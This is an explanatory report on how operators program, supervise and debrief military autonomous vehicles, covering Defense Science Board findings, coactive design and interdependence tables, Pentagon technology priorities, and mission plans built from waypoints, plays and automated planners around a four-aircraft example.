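# Human-machine interaction in military autonomy: programming, supervising and debriefing autonomous systems

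## What operators and autonomous systems do together over a mission

An autonomous system is a vehicle or program that carries out delegated tasks, within set limits, without step-by-step human commands. Military examples include aircraft that fly between points on a map and film the ground, underwater vehicles that survey the seabed for mines, and small tracked robots that handle bombs. Each needs an operator, a person of any rank or trade who sets the task, watches the vehicle when a radio link allows it, and interprets what it brings back.

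Much of the operator's work is supervisory control, which means directing a machine by goals and occasional corrections while its own software handles the moment-to-moment control. For example, the operator marks a search area and leaves the steering to the autopilot. Engineers use a different term, teleoperation, for steering with a joystick while watching the video picture. Supervisory control is older than today's drones. *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2016 slide presentation by Zacharias, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, places it in the 1970s to 1990s and gives the example of the flight management system, in which airline pilots enter a route and the computer flies it.

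The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) brings together many of the ideas in this field. The Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its task force finished collecting evidence in October 2011, after a decade of war in Afghanistan and most of one in Iraq. Commanders there had wanted surveillance and protection from roadside bombs immediately, so the military deployed uncrewed systems with little training or support. Crews often learned to use them in combat, and units added staff to work around their faults. The Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. Designers set these boundaries, and a human operator supervises every such system at some level.

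### Remote presence and taskable agents

The Board described two styles of teamwork between a person and a robot. In one, remote presence, the person uses the robot to see and act at a distance in real time. In bomb disposal, for example, a soldier behind cover drives a robot up to a suspected device, studies it through the robot's camera and places a charge beside it. Even with better computer vision, the soldier might still be needed, because a person may notice something that nobody programmed the robot to look for. But the camera shows less than the soldier would see in person, and driving the robot takes attention away from looking. A good design compensates for some of the lost view and automates some of the driving.

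A taskable agent is a machine that is given a whole mission and works alone until it returns. An underwater survey vehicle is the usual example, since the sea cuts off most communication. When the Board wrote, Navy crews processed the vehicle's data only after recovering it, and the operator could attend to other missions in the meantime.

The Board thought it a mistake to treat remote presence as a stopgap until software improves, and the taskable agent as the advanced form. It found that the mistake was common, with programmes treating every vehicle as either fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. This overlooks much useful software that helps a person who means to stay involved, such as guarded motion, which stops the robot short of an obstacle whatever the driver does, or cueing, which highlights a part of the picture worth a look. The choice between the two styles should depend on the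 mission. Covert surveillance may call for a vehicle that works by itself for weeks, while a special forces team may want a constant watch overhead.

When a machine is sent off alone, its interaction with people moves to the start and end of the mission. Before departure, the operator has to delegate the right task and confirm that the whole intent got across. After the return, somebody has to fit the findings into what people already know. Suppose an operator draws a rectangle on a chart for a vehicle to search for mines, and the vehicle's planning software trims one corner to save battery. If the operator misses this before launch, no one can correct it during the mission. Afterwards, the unsearched corner looks the same as a corner with no mines, unless the debriefing shows where the vehicle went. With remote presence, the operator can usually see a misunderstanding on the screen within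 seconds. The machine that needs the least attention while it works may therefore need the most careful briefing and debriefing. This is one reason for displaced transparency, which means giving the operator information before or after the mission, when there is time for it.

### The case against levels of autonomy

In 2012, planners usually planned an autonomous system by picking its level on a scale from full human control to full computer control. The armed services had turned such scales into roadmaps, with a higher level as the next milestone. The Board reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies based on such levels and advised the Pentagon to abandon the approach.

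The objection is partly historical. Most of the roadmaps drew on popular versions of early work for NASA by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Sheridan wanted a list of terms to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners read his list as a series of levels, each harder to build than the last, with a vehicle operating at one level at a time.

No single level of autonomy can describe a vehicle that does many things at once, because each task can have its own division of labour between operator and machine. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft may hold its altitude automatically and follow a route its operator drew, while the operator alone decides whether a truck in the picture matters. If the radio link then fails, the division of labour changes, though the aircraft is the same.

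The Board also blamed levels of autonomy for bad designs. A roadmap of machine functions directs money and programming effort to the machine, leaving less for the displays and tools that would let an operator confirm that the vehicle is pursuing the mission's priorities. Without them, operators have little reason to trust the vehicle. The resulting designs are brittle. They work in the situations their designers foresaw but fail in others, and commanders compensate by adding people. The top of the scale is also a problem because it suggests a machine beyond anyone's control. The Board answered that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers.

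The Board's argument about simultaneous functions is close to a matter of logic, and it is enough to refute the idea of one level per vehicle. The claim about harm is weaker. The Board relied on briefings and programme reviews, and did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not. The hasty wartime fielding it describes could account for a good share of the extra staff. The Board itself calls autonomy a continuum from human control to delegation, which is still a single scale, but without steps. The term "level" also remained in use, and four years later Zacharias's slides recommended autonomy levels that "can shift over time as needed". A level used this way, for one task at one moment, is much closer to what Sheridan meant, and most of the Board's complaint no longer applies.

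The Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers decide for each function what the person does and what the computer does, and then examine the result in three ways. The first is to look at the different users, from the vehicle's operator through the team leader to the mission commander. The second is to look at five trade-offs, such as peak performance against the ability to cope with surprises, which belong with the division of tasks. The third is to look at the timeline.

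### How the work shifts from launch to return

The timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, the people in charge specify how much authority they are delegating and the limits of that authority, while software can compute routes and contingency plans and carry out the take-off. During implementation, the vehicle mostly follows its route, and software can check for failed actions or for changes that make part of the plan obsolete. The Board left open whether the software may then replan by itself or must refer back to the operator. During termination, software can fly the vehicle home, land it and make a first pass through the data.

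Developers had put most of their effort into the routine middle of the mission, especially navigating a planned path. The Board thought they were missing easy gains at the start and end. Its example was the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft whose crews still took off and landed by hand. Automating both tasks could cut the aircraft's operating costs by 30%, according to the Board, but it did not explain how it reached that figure, which is best treated as a rough indication.

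The timeline also shows why the division of work between operator and software can't stay fixed throughout a mission. The operator leads during planning, the software does most of the work on a quiet transit, and the operator steps back in when something unexpected happens. Each change is a handover, the passing of control of a task between human and machine, and each can go wrong.

### Interaction as a technology area of its own

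The Board argued against leaving all this to the engineers who build each vehicle. It named six key areas in which advances would most benefit uncrewed systems: perception, planning, learning, human-robot interaction, natural language understanding and the coordination of several machines. It included human-robot interaction partly because the field draws on psychology and cognitive science as well as engineering, and so needs specialists whom a vehicle programme may not employ. The Board also said that military designers seldom used the solid knowledge researchers had built up, and that new research went mostly into assistive and entertainment robots, so work on military systems would need its own funding.

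Zacharias credits the Defense Science Board's 2012 recommendations with leading the Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest, which reviews research investments across the department, to organise itself around four areas. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Autonomy Communities of Interest* lists human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration first, followed by machine perception and reasoning, teams of autonomous systems, and testing. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Board made trust the central issue and called for systems whose users can readily tell whether a deployed machine is working within its competence.

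In 2022 Heidi Shyu, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, expanded its list of "critical technology areas" from 11 to 14, with "human-machine interfaces" among them, according to *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. That area officially included augmented and virtual reality and immersive training, so it covered infantry headsets as well as drone control stations.

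The Department of Defense's *Human Machine Interfaces (HMI) Critical Technology Area (CTA)* (2025), a roadmap from January of that year, describes very low investment in the human sciences behind these technologies, despite their place on the list. It says autonomous robots receive much attention, but "near zero" goes to how people will control them in real operations, without manual steering and with more than one robot per person. One reason it gives is that programme offices class interface requirements as secondary attributes of a system, which managers may waive or trade away when a project runs short. The roadmap is a bid for funds, and it gives no budget totals to support "near zero". Its point about waivable requirements is more specific and easier to believe.

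Human-machine interfaces kept their separate entry for less than four years. On 17 November 2025 Shyu's successor, Emil Michael, cut the list to six areas: applied artificial intelligence, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* reports that his office judged the old areas by their fit with the Secretary's priorities, their suitability for development "sprints" of 12 to 36 months, and their need for coordination from the top. That article and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* both suggest that parts of the work on human-machine interfaces could continue under applied AI, but this is their interpretation. The official quoted by Breaking Defense confirmed mergers only for the quantum area, though he said the directors of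 the old areas would stay in the research office. *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (McKenzie, 2025) quotes an earlier promise from Michael that subjects off the list would keep some effort and budget.

Six months later the position was no clearer. The *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee in May, says that each of the six areas has one accountable senior official and that the main research bodies, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), now answer to Michael. His account of applied AI covers commanders' decisions, intelligence, logistics and a chatbot platform with 1.4 million users, but does not mention interfaces.

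In 2026 the remaining work is spread across the armed services and their vehicle programmes. The *Human Systems Portfolio* web page of the Department of War, the Pentagon's new alternative name, still gives effective human-machine teaming as a goal and lists the Autonomy Community of Interest. The Air Force funds research on interfaces and teaming through a budget line called Human Effectiveness Applied Research, which also covers training, biology and the effects of radiation on the body. HigherGov's *Human Effectiveness Applied Research* shows a request of $133.9 million for fiscal 2026. The line stayed between $133 million and $139 million from 2022 to 2025, so the years on the critical list had little effect on it.

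The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research and development budget request for fiscal 2027, reduces applied research across the department from $7.9 billion to $6.1 billion. But it raises development funding for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, from $0.83 billion to $1.37 billion. Some of that increase may well pay for the pilots' controls and displays, but the budget gives only one figure for the whole programme. If interface work now depends mainly on vehicle programmes, the offices that run them are free, according to the 2025 roadmap, to give it up for other priorities.

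### An example mission

The following sections use a hypothetical mission as a running example, which does not describe any particular aircraft. One operator is responsible for four uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft take an hour to fly to the search area and spend an hour searching it. In the third hour, each aircraft either stays to watch something it has found or flies home. An adversary is jamming communications over part of the search area.

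| Stage | The aircraft | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Planning software proposes routes and backup plans | Sets the search area and the limits, then checks the plan |
| First hour | Fly to the search area | Monitors progress and passes on new information |
| Second hour | Search and flag possible finds; continue alone where jamming cuts the link | Judges the flagged images and redirects any aircraft still in contact |
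| Third hour | Watch a find, or return and land | Studies the live video and keeps track of the aircraft going home |
| After landing | Software sorts the recordings | Reconstructs what happened, including in the jammed area |

Controlling four aircraft is ambitious for one person. The Board cites a DARPA programme in which a single operator did so, but only while nothing went seriously wrong. The mission also mixes the two styles of teamwork. An aircraft that circles a find and sends back live video gives its operator remote presence. One that enters the jammed area becomes a taskable agent while it is there, with only the instructions it had when the link dropped, and its operator may not learn whether it found anything until it comes out.

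## Dividing the work between operator and machine

Designers have to decide which parts of a mission the operator does and which the machine does before they design the interface. The Defense Science Board found that designers often made this choice without noticing it, and so never asked how much crew, training and maintenance it would require. The Board wanted them to allocate each function explicitly, but gave no step-by-step procedure.

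Coactive design is an approach to human-robot systems that starts from the ways people and robots depend on each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that dividing the tasks is only part of the job, because every division creates new needs. For example, a blind person who needs a guide dog to find the way also needs some means of telling the dog where to go. Similarly, if an aircraft searches and its operator judges the finds, the operator has to see the finds and the aircraft has to receive the operator's decision.

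### Interdependence analysis

The main tool of coactive design is a table in which the analyst breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks and lists the capacities each one requires. Capacity means the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone or something needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot with the skills to fetch a drink lacks the capacity if it has too little battery charge for the trip.

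Next, the analyst lists the possible teams. In one, the robot performs the task and the operator supports it, and in another they swap roles. The performer and the supporter each get a colour, and what a colour means depends on the role.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Help would make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Help would make it more reliable |
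| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | The performer can't manage without this help |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can't help |

An orange supporter marks a hard dependency, which the team must provide for. Yellow and green supporters mark soft dependencies, which are chances to do better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that good teams differ from great ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies, but their only evidence is their own observations.

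The designers then choose which of these relationships to support, and work out what each side must know about the other and be able to change. The answers fall under three headings:

- Observability means making the relevant parts of one's own status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, observable to others. It includes being able to notice and interpret their signals.
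- Predictability means acting in ways "predictable enough that others can reasonably rely on them" when planning their own actions. It includes taking the others' likely actions into account.
- Directability means being able to direct the behaviour of others and to take direction from them. A warning or a suggestion counts, as well as an order.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the derivation with an earlier robot, built by the researcher Terrence Fong, that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. For a person to help, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask before driving on (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong used a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

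The aim is to provide just enough of all three to support the chosen relationships, because too many status messages can do as much harm as none. Whenever the designers add a feature, they have to recheck the table, because the change may have broken something elsewhere.

Johnson's team learned this in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, a contest in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link with at least half a second of delay. One task was to pick up a hose. The team automated the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it, but the replay kept failing. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance, but any fault still meant abandoning the attempt and recording again. In the final version, the operator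 could also change, repeat or skip a step.

Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 such scripts. Only half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the operators recovered from all eight failures. The team finished first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The ranking is weak evidence for the method because the teams also differed in programming skill, and Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. The eight recoveries are better evidence, at least for leaving the operator several ways to step in.

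### Three tasks from the example mission

The table below applies the method to the four-aircraft mission, with the aircraft as performer and the operator in support. The ratings are illustrative.

| Task | Aircraft | Operator's support | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the route | Green: holds its course unaided | Yellow: may know of new threats | Position, fuel, any departure from the route | The route ahead; what the aircraft does on lost link | New waypoints; an order to circle or come home |
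| Spotting a target | Yellow: misses some, and flags some rocks as trucks | Yellow: checks the flagged images | The image, its location, and any ground the camera missed | What the software flags, and when it will interrupt | Confirm, reject, or ask for a second pass |
| Deciding to stay or leave | Orange: can calculate fuel but can't judge what a find is worth | Orange: supplies that judgement | Fuel left, live video, positions of the other aircraft | Latest departure time; what happens if no answer comes | Stay, leave, or stay until a set time |

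With the roles swapped, the operator as performer gets orange for flying the route, because steering one aircraft by hand leaves too little attention for the other three. The operator is the better performer for deciding whether to stay or leave, with the aircraft supplying the fuel calculation.

When jamming cuts an aircraft's link, the whole support column turns red because no help can reach it. The aircraft can still fly its route and search, though it makes more mistakes in the search, but it can't make the third decision properly without help. It is far better to find this gap on paper than in flight, and designers have two ways to deal with it. They can have the operator settle the question before launch, with a rule such as "stay ten minutes, then leave", or they can keep the aircraft out of places where the question could arise.

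### What the method produced in naval studies

The Naval Postgraduate School, which teaches military officers, has used the method heavily. *MQ-25 Manned/Unmanned Teaming (MUM-T)* (Miller, 2021) counts more than a dozen theses based on it. One of the earlier theses, *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016), analysed a Marine reconnaissance team with air and ground robots. Zach treated each workable combination of performer and supporter as a path through the table. A team with several paths can switch when one fails, which Zach saw as the source of its resilience.

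The fullest set of requirements comes from five US Army majors. Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022), in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, studied a planned arrangement in which a crewed Marine aircraft launches a reconnaissance drone and shares control of it with a ground station. They took the drone as the main performer, with the aircrew and the ground station in support, and derived 50 requirements for 17 steps of the mission, from planning to debriefing. Among them were these:

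- While observing, the drone must store its sensor data for the whole mission and send a summary after any break in communication.
- Before a report goes up the chain of command, the crew or the ground station must be able to correct it. The drone might report two unknown trucks that the pilots recognise as friendly civilian vehicles.
- If it can't get back to base, the drone must be able to report where it is.
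- After the mission, the drone must have some way to explain its actions to people.

The drone must also monitor what the aircrew are doing, so that it can hold back a minor sighting while they are busy but warn them at once of a threat to their own aircraft. A designer who thought only about what the pilots need to see would probably have missed this requirement.

The list is uneven, however. Four of the 17 steps call for the same backup communications plan, and one requirement asks only for "a high automation level" that matches human response speed, which is too vague to test. Drake and colleagues also assumed that the drone could already identify targets, so their table doesn't cover what the crew would need if it couldn't.

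Miller himself studied the MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier-based tanker that refuels other aircraft. The operator sets altitudes, waypoints and holding patterns, and the autopilot flies them, which is less like remote piloting than Miller had expected. More importantly, he found that the tanker was designed on the assumption that communications and satellite navigation would work, although carriers often sail with their radios nearly silent. He recommended studying how people and aircraft would work together without either. He also asked whether the tanker should share digital planning software with the carrier's other aircraft, and wanted a common digital debriefing system for all of them.

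The programme office wanted an outside view and gave the researchers little access. For example, they did not see the results of the tanker's first refuelling of a fighter in June 2021. The method makes the assumption about communications hard to overlook, since nearly every table entry for a distant supporter presupposes a link, although a careful reader of the tanker's requirements might have noticed it without the table.

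### Five trade-offs for the whole system

Each row of an interdependence table covers one task, so a division of work can look sensible in every row and still fail as a whole. The Defense Science Board's five trade-offs can be used to check the overall division.

Fitness is the balance between the best performance in expected conditions and the ability to cope with surprises. Signs of a poor balance are occasional baffling breakdowns and staffing or training costs higher than those promised for the programme. The Board's example is the drone fleet. Planners expected to keep about 20 reconnaissance patrols in the air, but commanders later wanted 85 around the clock, and supporting a single patrol could take 170 people.

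The trade-off over plans is between following a plan efficiently and checking thoroughly that it still applies. A sign of imbalance is that a vehicle keeps to a plan that no longer fits the situation. The Board gives no case of this, but one could easily occur in the example mission. Suppose an aircraft flies an efficient search pattern over a valley after the trucks it is looking for have driven into the next one. If its software checks only whether the aircraft is on course, the mission will appear to the operator to be going perfectly.

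Impact concerns whether to concentrate decisions and action in one unit or spread them over several. The warning signs are coordination so burdensome that units leave their machines idle, or a headquarters that manages every vehicle in detail. The Board mentions stealth missions, in which a vehicle may need to make more decisions on board.

Balancing perspectives means weighing local detail against the wider picture. Having more data than people can use is a sign that the balance is wrong. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot.

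Responsibility concerns who looks after short-term and long-term goals. The Board tells reviewers to watch for failures that everyone attributes to "human error", and for units that pass risk or blame to one another. Its example is again the Predator, which it thought would cost less to run if software took over responsibility for take-off and landing.

The Board offers no way to measure any of these balances, and it calls for a formal measure of brittleness. Most of its warning signs also appear only once a system is in service, when changing the division of work is expensive. For a new design, the five balances are better used as review questions.

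### The case for simpler schemes

In fixed function allocation, the older method, the designer permanently assigns each task to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. The method dates to 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues compared what people and machines do well. Levels of automation allow finer divisions. At one level, for example, the software acts unless the operator objects. Some systems change the level during a mission.

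Johnson and colleagues object that whether the human or the machine performs a task better may depend on the situation, and that assigning tasks does not settle how to coordinate them. Adjustable levels of automation help with the first problem, but someone then has to decide what to adjust and when, and the effect on the rest of the system is hard to foresee. Jamieson and Skraaning make the more practical objection that allocation methods presumed large amounts of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. According to a 1985 review they quote, such methods were hard to apply.

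The same objection applies to interdependence analysis. A cell is rated green or yellow depending on how reliable the human or the machine is, and in the naval studies the analysts based these ratings largely on their own judgement.

The best evidence for simple allocation comes from outside the military. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did worse on decision tasks but better on creative ones. They also tended to do worse when the AI was the stronger partner and better when it was not. If that holds for military work, adding a human check to a task the machine already does better could make the result worse.

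The finding may not hold for flying and searching, which differ from the tasks in most such studies. Doing well in the comparison is also hard because a designer has to know in advance which partner will be better, and perhaps nobody does in a jammed or unfamiliar place.

Still, simple allocation has advantages. Every supporting relationship requires attention, bandwidth and testing, while a fixed division is easy to teach and makes it clear who was responsible for what. Johnson's team used a fixed division where the choice was clear. They left balance entirely to the robot, because no operator could correct a stumble over a half-second delay, and left recognising the hose entirely to the operator, who would always be more reliable than their software. A sensible designer might fill in the table, assign the clear-cut tasks to one side, and save the more elaborate support for tasks that neither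 side does reliably alone.

### Teammate or tool

Much of this literature calls the machine a teammate. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) wanted machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argued for "teaming intelligence", by which they meant choosing and building AI capabilities so that the machine works well with others. In *Implications of Co-Active Design on Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Naval UxS/AI Operations*, Boger, Miller and colleagues (2018) thought that many in the Pentagon saw the fully autonomous vehicle as the ultimate goal. Boger and colleagues placed more value on interdependence, with people and machines adjusting their efforts to each other as the situation changes. All of them used the idea of a teammate to stop engineers from perfecting a machine in isolation and leaving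 the operator to adapt to it.

The opposing worry is that such words suggest abilities the machine doesn't have. Wilson and colleagues argue that language about AI shapes how people perceive and behave towards it, and they note that "collaboration" risks making software sound human. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop", which lets a developer imply safety without specifying what the person can see or change. They accept that a remotely supervised robot has a real control loop, so their criticism applies less directly to military vehicles than to decision software. But "teammate" can be just as vague, and it can also blur responsibility because an aircraft can't be held accountable for a mistake as a human teammate can.

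The drone study by Drake and colleagues supports both sides. They took the idea of holding back minor reports from foot patrols, where a soldier waits to speak while the leader is on the radio, so the comparison with a human teammate led to a useful requirement. But they also warn that aircrews leave much unsaid in their radio messages and that the drone will not infer it. A pilot who treats the drone as a teammate is more likely to forget that. The word "teammate" is therefore safer in a design meeting than in a cockpit, where the crew need to know exactly which messages the drone can interpret.

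## Programming the mission

After designers have divided the work, the operator has to specify the machine's share of a particular mission, usually starting from an order written for people. US doctrine defines a mission as a task plus a purpose, and a full order covers who acts, what they do, when, where and why. A lieutenant who has to search a valley because a convoy will cross it at dawn can infer from that purpose, for example, that the ford needs checking if the bridge is down. An autopilot can use the purpose only after somebody has turned it into places, priorities and limits, so programming a mission consists largely of writing down what a human subordinate would work out.

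Much mission planning is still done by hand. In *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), draw on interviews and workshops with German air force pilots. The paper covers manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), in which crewed aircraft fly with uncrewed ones. It describes planning with pencil and paper, which takes a long time and produces rather simple plans. Crews can switch to an alternative in flight only if somebody prepared it before the mission.

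### What a complete plan contains

The table lists the parts of a plan, with example entries for the four-aircraft mission. Each aircraft carries fuel for 270 minutes, and the flight home takes 60.

| Part of the plan | Entry for the example mission |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find and photograph trucks |
| Area | Eight sectors; one aircraft needs 30 minutes for each |
| Route, or freedom of route | A fixed corridor to the area, then any path within a sector |
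| Priorities | Sectors 5 and 6, along the main road, count double |
| Forbidden areas and actions | Never cross the border or descend below 1,500 metres |
| Authority limits | Circle a possible find for ten minutes without asking; stay longer only with the operator's approval |
| Time and fuel limits | Stop searching at minute 120; start for home by minute 180, which leaves 30 minutes of fuel in reserve |
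| Lost link | After five minutes without contact, continue the search alone; leave the area at minute 120 and report |
| Failures | Camera: go home. Engine: land at the nearer of two listed airstrips |
| Surprises | New radar threat: leave its range and go on to the next sector |

Lost link is the loss of communication between operator and vehicle. The rule for handling it needs a timer, because radio contact often drops for a few seconds. A ten-second timer might make an aircraft abandon its search whenever a hill gets in the way, while a twenty-minute timer might let it spend all that time on a task the operator has been trying to cancel. The rule also needs an action, and the usual choices are to carry on, go back to where the link last worked, circle at an agreed point, or go home. Going back works well when a hill has blocked the signal but badly against jamming, since the adversary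 can then end the search by switching on a transmitter. The rule should also cover what the aircraft does when the link returns. If the operator expects it to wait for orders and it resumes its old task at once, the next instruction may make matters worse.

Rules can also conflict. If the camera fails while the link is down, one rule sends the aircraft home and another keeps it in the search area, so the plan has to rank them. A reasonable ranking puts avoiding the ground and other aircraft first, then forbidden areas, fuel, failures, lost link and finally the search. This still leaves hard cases, such as an aircraft with a failing engine when the only airstrip within reach lies across the forbidden border. A commander should decide before launch whether it may land there.

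Some settings that look technical give the machine authority to act. Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026) lists "AI decision thresholds" and rules of engagement among the items that the US Navy wants to add to its planning software. A threshold might be the score, from 0 to 1, at which recognition software treats a shape as a truck and the aircraft starts to circle. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 would detect more trucks, but the aircraft would also spend more of the mission circling rocks that the software had mistaken for trucks.

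### Waypoints

The oldest way to express a plan is a list of waypoints. Each waypoint has a latitude, a longitude and an altitude, and usually a speed or an arrival time. It also has an acceptance radius, the distance at which the autopilot counts the point as reached and turns towards the next. Many systems let the operator attach an action to a waypoint, such as starting the camera.

Waypoints suit a transit through shared airspace because everyone can see in advance where the aircraft will be and when. They work poorly when the situation changes, because the list does not record why each point was chosen. The autopilot will also follow entries that are mistyped or unsafe for the terrain. An altitude of 500 metres above sea level is safe at the coast but would take the aircraft into a 600-metre hill. Four aircraft with 30 waypoints each need 120 entries, and moving the search area by a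 few kilometres may invalidate most of them.

*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, that tested what changes when software takes over part of this work. The researchers, who were developing a toolset called PETAAR (Planning Execution to After-Action Review), recruited 22 cadets, staff and faculty aged 19 to 77. Each participant moved four simulated robots across a flat field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines on the map to radio for permission to continue.

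Each participant did the task twice, once in each condition, and the researchers varied the order. In one condition participants placed a waypoint for each robot at each line, 12 in all. In the other they placed a single waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots formed the wedge by themselves. Every 30 seconds a researcher asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other, to measure how well the participant was following the situation.

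| Average result | A waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Workload reported, 0 to 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability rating, 0 to 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Only the formation scores and the answers to the questions differed significantly. The formation result was certain in advance, because the software held a perfect wedge whatever the participant did. Of the 22 people who controlled the robots by hand, only six kept the wedge throughout without a near-collision, and four had collisions, although the robots only had to travel in a straight line and nothing else was moving.

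The gain in awareness is real but small. A four-minute run allows about eight questions, so five percentage points is less than half a question per person. The gain may not come from the team waypoint either, because the two conditions used different programs. With the team waypoint, participants planned the whole route before the robots moved, whereas with individual waypoints they planned each stretch during the mission. Planning early may have freed their attention. The lack of a difference in workload is unsurprising because the task was easy, with scores below 15 out of 100 in both conditions. Aldridge and colleagues had also calculated that a full study would need 36 participants. Their result supports letting the robots keep formation themselves, but it doesn't show that this saves time.

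### Plays

A play is a named, pre-built team behaviour that the operator selects and adjusts with a few settings. The word comes from team sports, where a captain calls a play and everyone knows their part. In the example mission, the operator might call "watch this point", mark a crossroads on the map and set a duration of 40 minutes. The software would choose an aircraft with enough fuel and a working camera, calculate its route and circling pattern, and send a second aircraft to take over if the first runs low on fuel.

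The best-known military example is IMPACT, a prototype US control station for mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes how its operator calls plays through pictorial icons. The operator can choose anything from manual control to full autonomy for each vehicle or task, and so can call a play for one aircraft while steering another by hand. The station can also present several courses of action, and it displays the status of plays in progress.

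Plays suit recurring tasks and give a crew a shared vocabulary, but somebody has to foresee each task. An operator who needs something slightly different may call the nearest play and hope its settings can be adjusted enough. Defaults can also cause trouble. If "watch this point" assumes a circle with a two-kilometre radius and the point is a crossroads one kilometre from the border, the operator has ordered a border crossing without typing anything wrong. Two plays may also need the same aircraft, so the software needs a rule for which takes priority.

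Calhoun and colleagues assessed IMPACT's design against questions that transport planning experts had drawn from their design experience to guide designers in other fields. This is a useful check for gaps, but it doesn't measure how well operators perform. The researchers also recommended more research on two-way communication and on directing the vehicles in complex missions where several must cooperate.

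### Goals and constraints for a planner

An automated planner is software that works out the steps itself. The operator supplies the desired result and the limits, and engineers supply a model of what each vehicle can do. The model consists of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the vehicle can start the action and effects that the planner treats as true afterwards.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
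|---|---|---|
| Fly from A to B | The aircraft is at A; the route avoids forbidden areas; the fuel covers this leg, the flight home and the reserve | The aircraft is at B; fuel falls by the length of the leg |
| Search a sector | The aircraft is at the sector; the camera works; the fuel covers 30 minutes, the flight home and the reserve | The sector counts as searched; fuel falls by 30 minutes |
| Watch a find | The aircraft is at the find; the operator has approved or the ten-minute allowance has not run out; the fuel covers the stay, the flight home and the reserve | The find is under observation; fuel falls by the length of the stay |

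Suppose the goal is "sectors 5 and 6 searched" and an aircraft is at its base with 270 minutes of fuel. One common planning method works backwards from the goal. Only the search action makes a sector count as searched, and it requires an aircraft at the sector. Only the fly action can put one there, so the planner schedules the flight first. The flight takes 60 minutes and leaves 210. To start a search, the aircraft needs 120 minutes of fuel, made up of 30 for the sector, 60 for the flight home and 30 in reserve, so the search can go ahead. After searching both sectors, the aircraft has 150 minutes left, ignoring the short flight between them. It needs 90 to get home with its reserve, so it can spend an hour watching anything it finds.

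Usually many plans would work, and the planner needs a way to rank them. One simple score adds up the value of the sectors searched and subtracts a penalty for the expected number of aircraft lost. If sector 5 is worth 10 points and an aircraft is worth 100, the planner will accept up to a 10% added chance of losing an aircraft to search that sector. If the aircraft is worth 50 points, it will accept up to 20%. An operator who adjusts these numbers is deciding how much risk to accept, and the screen should present the choice in terms of risk.

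Automated planners suit missions with many vehicles and many interacting limits, where a person would need hours to find a good plan. A planner can also report that no plan meets all the limits, which a waypoint list can't do. But it will break a limit that the operator forgot to enter if that improves the plan. It also relies on a model that assumes every search succeeds. If there was fog over a sector, the screen may show the plan as complete while the ground remains unseen.

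Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, show how priorities let a person correct a planner without taking over its work. In their example, software has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot has fallen behind schedule and the task has become urgent. The operator can raise the weight on timeliness and let the software propose a new plan, or suggest sending an aircraft and have the software work out the consequences.

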